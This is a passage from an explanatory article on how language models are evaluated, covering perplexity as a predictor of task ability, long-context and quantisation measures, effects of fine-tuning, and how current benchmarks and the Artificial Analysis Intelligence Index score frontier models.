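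SQuAD separates billion-parameter models well, but the ranking of small models on it does little to predict the ranking of large ones, whichever score is used. Perhaps models with 150 million parameters are too weak at the task for their differences to mean much. Using bits per byte also raised the error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's SQuAD result from 7.6% to 27.8%.

Developers of small models have adopted the measure anyway, because accuracy fluctuates so much. *The COUNT* (2026) uses bits per byte of the reference answers on 74 tasks as its main task score, alongside loss on eleven text collections, including WikiText-103. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy varied far more than loss from one saved version to the next. But when the task results showed a clear best batch size (the amount of text per training step), it was about the same as the best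 batch size for loss. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained with altered copies of the text had better average accuracy than the model trained without them, but the models' ranking by loss only loosely matched their ranking by accuracy.

### Which text to hold out

Prediction is usually scored on a random part of the training data, which can be a poor choice. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the Russian company Yandex used such scores to look for the best settings for a large model. To check them, the team halved the recommended batch size and adjusted the learning rate, the size of each change to the weights. If the recommended settings had been right, this should not have helped, but it improved ten test results, worsened one and made no clear difference to 48.

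The team then ranked several models by loss and by average test score, and compared the two rankings. Agreement was only 42% when they measured loss on held-out training documents. If this figure is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order, it is slightly worse than guessing. Agreement rose to 87% with selected web pages, 93% with text from benchmarks and 94% with selected code. The last figure is partly circular, because the team had chosen the code for its agreement with programming tests.

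*Paloma* (2023) scores models separately on different sources of text rather than on a single mixture. Huang and colleagues cite it when noting that a model that predicts one collection of text well may not predict another well. This fits their own finding that the text has to suit the ability being forecast.

Other researchers use individual tokens instead of averaging over all of them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to forecast task accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier results. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) searches web text for the tokens whose perplexity best predicts scores on each benchmark. With so many tokens to choose from, some will match those scores by chance in a limited set of models, so the selection needs to be checked on new models.

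### Long documents

An average over a whole document can hide a failure to use its earlier parts. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 tokens in a report, such as a name from the first page, are predictable only from distant text. A model that uses this text gives each of them a probability of 90%, while one that ignores it gives them 1%. If the models are otherwise equal, their perplexities differ by a factor of

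exp(20 × ln(90) / 10,000) ≈ 1.009,

or less than 1%. Yet a question about that name would separate them immediately.

*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) tested three models with long input windows and found that their perplexity did not match their results on most long-text tasks. Llama 2 had a similar perplexity even though it can read only 4,096 tokens. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports that rescaling the numbers that mark each token's position lowered a Llama 2 model's perplexity on arithmetic texts of 8,192 tokens from over 100 to 4.39, but the model still could not do the arithmetic at that length.

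Prediction scores forecast other abilities better when the models being compared are more alike. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes experiments that used several methods to extend the context window of one base model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Perplexity on long government reports correlated significantly with results on long-text tasks. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) also found a general correlation, but only for methods that keep attention exact. LM-Infinite, which saves computation by skipping most of the distant text, had good perplexity at 32,000 tokens but failed on tasks beyond 4,000.

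A measure called LongPPL deals with the problem directly by scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text. As *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains, a reference model predicts each token twice, once from the full text and once from a nearby part. A token counts if the full text makes it much easier to predict and it is not still hard afterwards. If K is the set of these tokens,

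LongPPL = exp(−(1/|K|) Σ log P(xₜ | all earlier tokens)), summed over the tokens in K.

In the example above, LongPPL would be 1.1 for one model and 100 for the other. The score is unstable when a document has few such tokens, so the 2026 study skipped documents with fewer than ten.

### Compressed models

Developers often quantise a finished model, storing its numbers with fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. They usually check the result by comparing perplexity before and after. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) concludes that perplexity generally ranks the methods correctly but understates the damage. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on TriviaQA questions, answered from memory, fell by 10% to 23%. Accuracy fell most on rarely mentioned facts, which make up little of an ordinary text and so have little effect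 on perplexity. The ranking was also unreliable when rounding errors did not behave like random noise.

Perplexity can also make a compressed model look worse than it is. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) describes a quantised coding model that still solved 76 of 164 programming tasks, although its perplexity was about six times that of the original. Perplexity increased by between 27 and 5,700 times in every unusable file that the study measured, so it works well as a check for gross failures.

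A model's average score can also stay the same while its individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressed models got some questions wrong that the original models had got right, and got about as many right that the originals had got wrong. If five answers out of 100 change in each direction, accuracy stays the same although ten answers are different. The compressed models were also significantly worse at writing free-form replies.

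The same cancelling can happen in perplexity. Suppose that at two places in a text, the original model gives "large" 60% and "big" 30%, and the compressed model gives them 30% and 60%. If the text has "large" in one place and "big" in the other, the product is 0.18 for both models, so their perplexity is equal. Yet they prefer different words in both places. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original probabilities P and the compressed ones Q:

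D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero only if the two models agree completely, and about 0.21 at each place in the example. It measures how much a model has changed, but not whether the change is for the worse. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found the same in practice.

Perplexity's ability to forecast accuracy after compression also depends on how a task is scored. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), the strength of the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ. HellaSwag is scored by comparing the probabilities of whole endings, which is close to measuring perplexity, while a BoolQ score depends on a single "yes" or "no".

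### After further training

Two models can predict text equally well and still differ in how much they gain from training on a task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Once their models had almost reached it, longer training and larger size still improved results on tasks such as QNLI, though the loss hardly changed. In the better models, small changes to the weights raised the loss only slightly, and they argue that ordinary training favours such weights. The experiment does not show that large generative models often differ in this way, because the models it tested filled in blanks, as BERT does, and real text is too complex for today's models to reach the lowest possible loss.

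Experiments with generative models give more direct reasons for caution about prediction scores. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each on three kinds of task. Across 1,225 pairs, the variant with better perplexity performed better after fine-tuning only 33% to 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. This is probably largely because some variants were trained to fill in missing passages instead of predicting the next token, which can help with fine-tuning while making next-token predictions worse. Few-shot results on questions with supporting documents identified the better variant 70% to 77% of the time.

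In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) varied only the learning rate. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. Keeping it constant gave an 8-billion-parameter model a loss 0.127 higher than the best alternative, or a perplexity about 14% higher. After being trained to follow instructions, however, this model had the highest average score on three tests, by 1.1 points. The billion-parameter version showed the same reversal, but its 0.3-point lead could be chance.

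More pretraining can have a similar effect. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model, kept improving as a base model between 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction training, however, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of written replies.

So a close correlation among base models does not show that held-out loss can rank models trained to follow instructions. Measuring the loss again after that training doesn't solve the problem, because a chat model can get worse at predicting other people's text while its answers improve. Huang and colleagues left such models out of their study for this reason. They cite early evidence that a base model's loss predicts its mathematical ability after fine-tuning, but only for models in the Llama family.

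## Which tests generative models are reported on today

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now report new models' results mainly on tests of science, mathematics, programming and office work. Researchers still use the older tests in work on base models, new architectures, compression and encoders, where they can read a model's probabilities or add a task head.

The table below compares nine documents from 2025 and 2026. The selection includes at least one document for each kind of work and favours recent ones with detailed results, so it illustrates current practice but doesn't show how common each test is. The table covers only the main results, so older tests may still appear in a document's appendix.

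Two of the documents describe open base models, whose weights anyone can download: *Olmo 3* (2025), on models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *OPEN-1B* (2026), on a billion-parameter model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes the architecture of a relative of Olmo 3 that combines attention with recurrent layers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarises OpenAI's announcement of 17 November. The Decoder gives the launch scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which has since had two upgrades. Kellogg's *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025) reproduces the results of Gemini 3 Pro, which is a generation behind Google's current models. The other three documents are the encoder study by Weller and colleagues, the KronLSTM paper by Hartl and colleagues, and *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*.

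| Document | Subject | Main tests | Older tests among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | open base models | mathematics, code, multiple choice, short written answers | SQuAD, LAMBADA |
| *OPEN-1B* | open base model | HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K and others | BoolQ, from SuperGLUE |
| Newsroom America | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science, FrontierCode 2.0 and others | none |
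| The Decoder | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierCode, a finance test | none |
| Kellogg | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and others | none |
| *Olmo Hybrid* | architecture | the same groups as Olmo 3 | SQuAD, LAMBADA |
| Hartl and colleagues | architecture | prediction and multiple choice | LAMBADA |
| *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation* | compression | perplexity, HellaSwag, BoolQ | BoolQ, from SuperGLUE |
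| Weller and colleagues | encoders and matched generators | GLUE and document search for encoders, zero-shot tasks for generators | GLUE, LAMBADA |

WikiText is still used, although it is missing from the last column. Olmo 3's held-out text includes part of it, and researchers often use it to measure the perplexity of compressed models.

In the Olmo suite, SQuAD and LAMBADA belong to GenQA, a group of tasks with short written answers whose scores are averaged. *Olmo Hybrid* reports GenQA scores of 72.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 71.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. But Qwen, which was trained on six times as many tokens, leads by 67.2 to 54.6 in mathematics and by 46.2 to 30.9 in code. A developer who looked only at GenQA would conclude that the two models were about equally good.

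### Choosing among answers

The tests closest to GLUE in form are multiple choice. In one HellaSwag item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The model has to choose the most likely of four endings, and the correct one is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. Only the probabilities the model assigns to the endings count, so even a weak base model can take the test.

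MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In one physics question, a dropped ball accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, and the model must choose the ball's acceleration just after someone throws it downwards instead. The correct answer is that the acceleration is the same. The other options are that it is greater, that it is smaller, and that it depends on the speed of the throw.

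MMLU is too hard for very small models. *OPEN-1B* reports that OLMo 2 1B, an earlier open model trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 67.5% on HellaSwag but only 26.9% on MMLU. Guessing would give 25% on either. The low MMLU score may partly reflect the letter format, which also lowered GPT-NeoX's scores. The OPEN-1B team ran the ten tasks in their standard average both in the letter format and by comparing full answers, and reported the better score for each. This avoids penalising a model for struggling with the letter format, but taking the better of two results also raises scores slightly by chance.

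Larger models have long scored too high on MMLU for it to distinguish between them, so developers moved to harder questions. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, contains 198 questions. Kellogg gives GPQA Diamond scores from November 2025 of 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 88.1% for GPT-5.1 and 83.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.1 is seven or eight questions, which could be chance.

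### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics, a model can write its own solution and a program can still mark the result, because the answer is a number or a formula. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model has to find the total. The program compares the final number in the reply with the correct answer, 72. Guessing is unlikely to work, and OLMo 2 1B scored only 3.3% on GSM8K.

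A small amount of well-chosen training text can change mathematics scores greatly. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in its main stage. A second stage, called midtraining, included extra text on science and mathematics and brought the total to 6 trillion. *Olmo 3* reports that the model's mathematics average rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during midtraining, while its GenQA average rose only from 68.5 to 71.3. A third stage, which taught the model to handle longer texts, lowered the mathematics average to 54.4. The model may have become much better at mathematics, but a comparison between base models at this level depends heavily on what each one trained on last.

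The leading models can now solve math problems far harder than those set in school. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A program can mark code by running it. If a task asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, the program might run the function on 3, 9 and 4 and check that it returns 4. It doesn't matter how the model names its variables or which method it chooses, so this kind of marking avoids the Key Problem. But the tests can miss mistakes. If no test includes a list with two equal numbers, a function that fails on such lists can still get full marks.

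Newer programming tests use whole software projects and add quality checks. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks that require changes to open-source projects. Each change must pass automatic tests, and a language model checks it against a list of criteria. Failing any compulsory criterion gives a score of zero. The strictness of the marking and the choice of tasks can greatly affect scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on an earlier version of FrontierCode, but The Decoder reports that it scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which also uses real software projects.

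### Free text judged by people or models

GLGE, from 2020, was an early attempt to build a counterpart to GLUE for text generation. One of its eight tasks reverses SQuAD: the model gets a passage and an answer and writes the question. GLGE scores outputs mostly by their overlap with a reference text, which has the same drawback as SQuAD's F1.

Developers now often grade answers against a list of criteria instead of a reference text. In GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, a model answers from a document it is given, as in SQuAD, but the documents are much longer. The test has 100 tasks, with 4,592 pages of documents and 1,275 criteria in total. In the version run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation, a language model checks each answer, which counts only if it meets every criterion for the task. A task has about 13 criteria on average, so a model that had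 a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, would pass only about half the tasks.

HealthBench grades replies to 5,000 health conversations against lists of criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the score as adjusted for length. Without such an adjustment, a model could gain points by writing longer replies that happened to cover more of the criteria.

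Another method is to show a judge two pieces of work and ask which is better. The results of many such comparisons give each model an Elo rating, a system that began in chess. On the usual scale, a model with rating A should win against one with rating B with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* rated GPT-6.2 Astra at 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1271 on AA-3D, in which people judge interactive 3D scenes that the models build. Under the rating formula, a judge would prefer Astra's scene 57% of the time. The ratings do not show whether either model's scenes were good enough to use, since two poor models could have the same ratings as two excellent ones.

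### Long tasks done with tools

Many recent tests give a model a computer and a job that takes many steps. AutomationBench-AA, for example, simulates business software such as email, spreadsheets and customer databases. A task might be to mark an invoice as overdue and notify the finance department, without sending anything to the customer. At the end, a program checks the state of the simulated software. The model's score is the share of objectives it achieved, so four out of five gives 80%, but the score falls to zero if the model did something forbidden, such as emailing the customer.

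Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. The Next Web gives scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses ordinary desktop programs, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

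Such scores also depend on the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The Decoder noted that Claude Opus 5 used Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, when it shared first place in a ranking of programming ability. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 with OpenAI's harness, Codex, so comparing the two results partly means comparing the harnesses.

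Companies also describe single projects that have no score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designed three working electronic devices. These results are much more impressive than a few extra points on a test, but they don't help compare models, because nobody has given the same projects to a competing model under the same conditions.

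### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index combines nine tests into one score, much as GLUE did. Version 5.0.1 gives equal weight to office work, programming, science and general knowledge.

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | produce files for long business projects | lists of criteria and comparisons with other models' work |
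| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | change open-source software | automatic tests and a list of criteria |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | carry out scientific work on a computer | automatic tests |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | answer factual questions or admit ignorance | accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | carry out tasks by typing commands | automatic tests |
| CritPt, hard subset | 10% | solve physics problems | a grading program checks numbers, formulas or code |
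| HLE-Diamond | 10% | answer difficult academic questions | a language model compares the answer with a reference |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | use simulated business software | automatic checks of the result |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | answer from long documents | a language model checks every criterion |

None of the nine tests is multiple-choice. Five of them, which together carry 60% of the weight, require a model to work on a computer or change existing software.

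Averaging such different scores requires some arbitrary choices. Most of the tests give a percentage, but AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, which the index converts with the formula

(Elo − 500) / 2000,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A model that gains 100 Elo points therefore gains 5% of the test's 15 points, or 0.75 points on the index. To gain as much from Terminal-Bench 4.0, it would have to score 7.5 percentage points higher. Nothing about the two tests makes these gains equal, and another formula would value them differently.

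Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model's score on the company's index as 65, the highest of any model. On 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. A one-point difference is weak evidence of which model is better for a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the index but three points lower on a separate programming index, mostly because it left out key facts when answering questions about code.

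A model can also get a high total despite a serious weakness, as it could with the GLUE average. AA-Omniscience measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, guesses in 59% of those cases. The guessing rate counts for 5% of the index, so Astra loses only about three points for it.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

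Most of these tests measure how difficult a task a model can manage. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how reliably models answer questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill.

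The team at Google asked each model every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five correct answers out of six, ordinary accuracy is 83%, but this score is only 5/15, or 33%. For a family, the team multiplied the scores of its four questions, which gives the probability of 16 correct answers out of 16.

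| Model | Accuracy on one try, % | Four of four correct on one question, % | All 16 correct in a family, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

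The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% on whole families of questions. This stricter rule widens small gaps in accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on families.

Inconsistency explains only part of the lower family scores. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever got a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. If each answer had had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, the model would have got all 16 answers right in only 70% of families. It did so in 92%, because it failed the same dozen or so questions almost every time, and these fell in about ten families. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

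People also get some of these questions wrong. Four people tried each original question, and their accuracy on the final set was 90.8%, lower than the best models' accuracy on one try. This overstates how well people do, because the team had removed questions that fewer than three of the four could answer. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question more than once. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question in a family correctly, independently of the others, that person would get all four right 68% of the time.

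The team also chose questions that models were likely to get wrong. It kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and applied a similar rule to the variants. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a model fails on ordinary easy questions, but better evidence of where the remaining failures are. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects. On families without pictures, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

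Even so, the stricter score is useful to anyone who wants to automate a task. A model that succeeds five times out of six scores 83% on most tests, including most of those in the Intelligence Index, but it may be useless to a company that runs the same procedure thousands of times.

### Old faults in the new tests

New tests become too easy at least as fast as GLUE did. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, while its predecessor scored 7.8%, according to The Next Web. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says evaluations are "being outpaced by the progress they were built to measure".

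Artificial Analysis deals with this by replacing tests in its index. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the programming test LiveCodeBench, as VentureBeat reported. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June, gave more weight to tasks done with tools. Such changes keep the index useful for comparing current models but make it unreliable for measuring progress. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, its highest for any model so far. It also lists the same model with a top score of 50, presumably from the harder version 5. Comparing the September score with Claude Fable 5.2's 65 would wrongly suggest that the upgrade had made the model slightly worse.

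Harder questions are also harder to write correctly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions, and HLE-Diamond is a selection from it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 HLE-Diamond physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts re-mark models' answers for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and concluded that the leading physics benchmarks are close to saturation. Low scores on such tests can therefore understate how good models are at physics.

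Contamination remains a risk for every test whose questions are public, so many developers now keep questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the rest. In version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, tests with private questions made up 45% of the weight, according to the list Artificial Analysis published. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. The physicists found the 16 bad answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because they could read the questions.

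Scores also depend on which language model grades the answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader for some of its tests in August 2026, most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points, more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other.

Safety measures have made scores harder to interpret, a problem GLUE never had. When Claude Fable 5 received a request that its safeguards did not allow, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, while Vals AI, another testing company, published scores with and without them. Including these answers measures what a customer gets, while excluding them comes closer to measuring the new model itself. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2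 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, it noted that the Claude score left out nine tasks for this reason.

A model's settings can affect its score more than any of this. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much effort the model puts into this. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8.0% of families at the lowest setting and 44.7% at a high one. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%.
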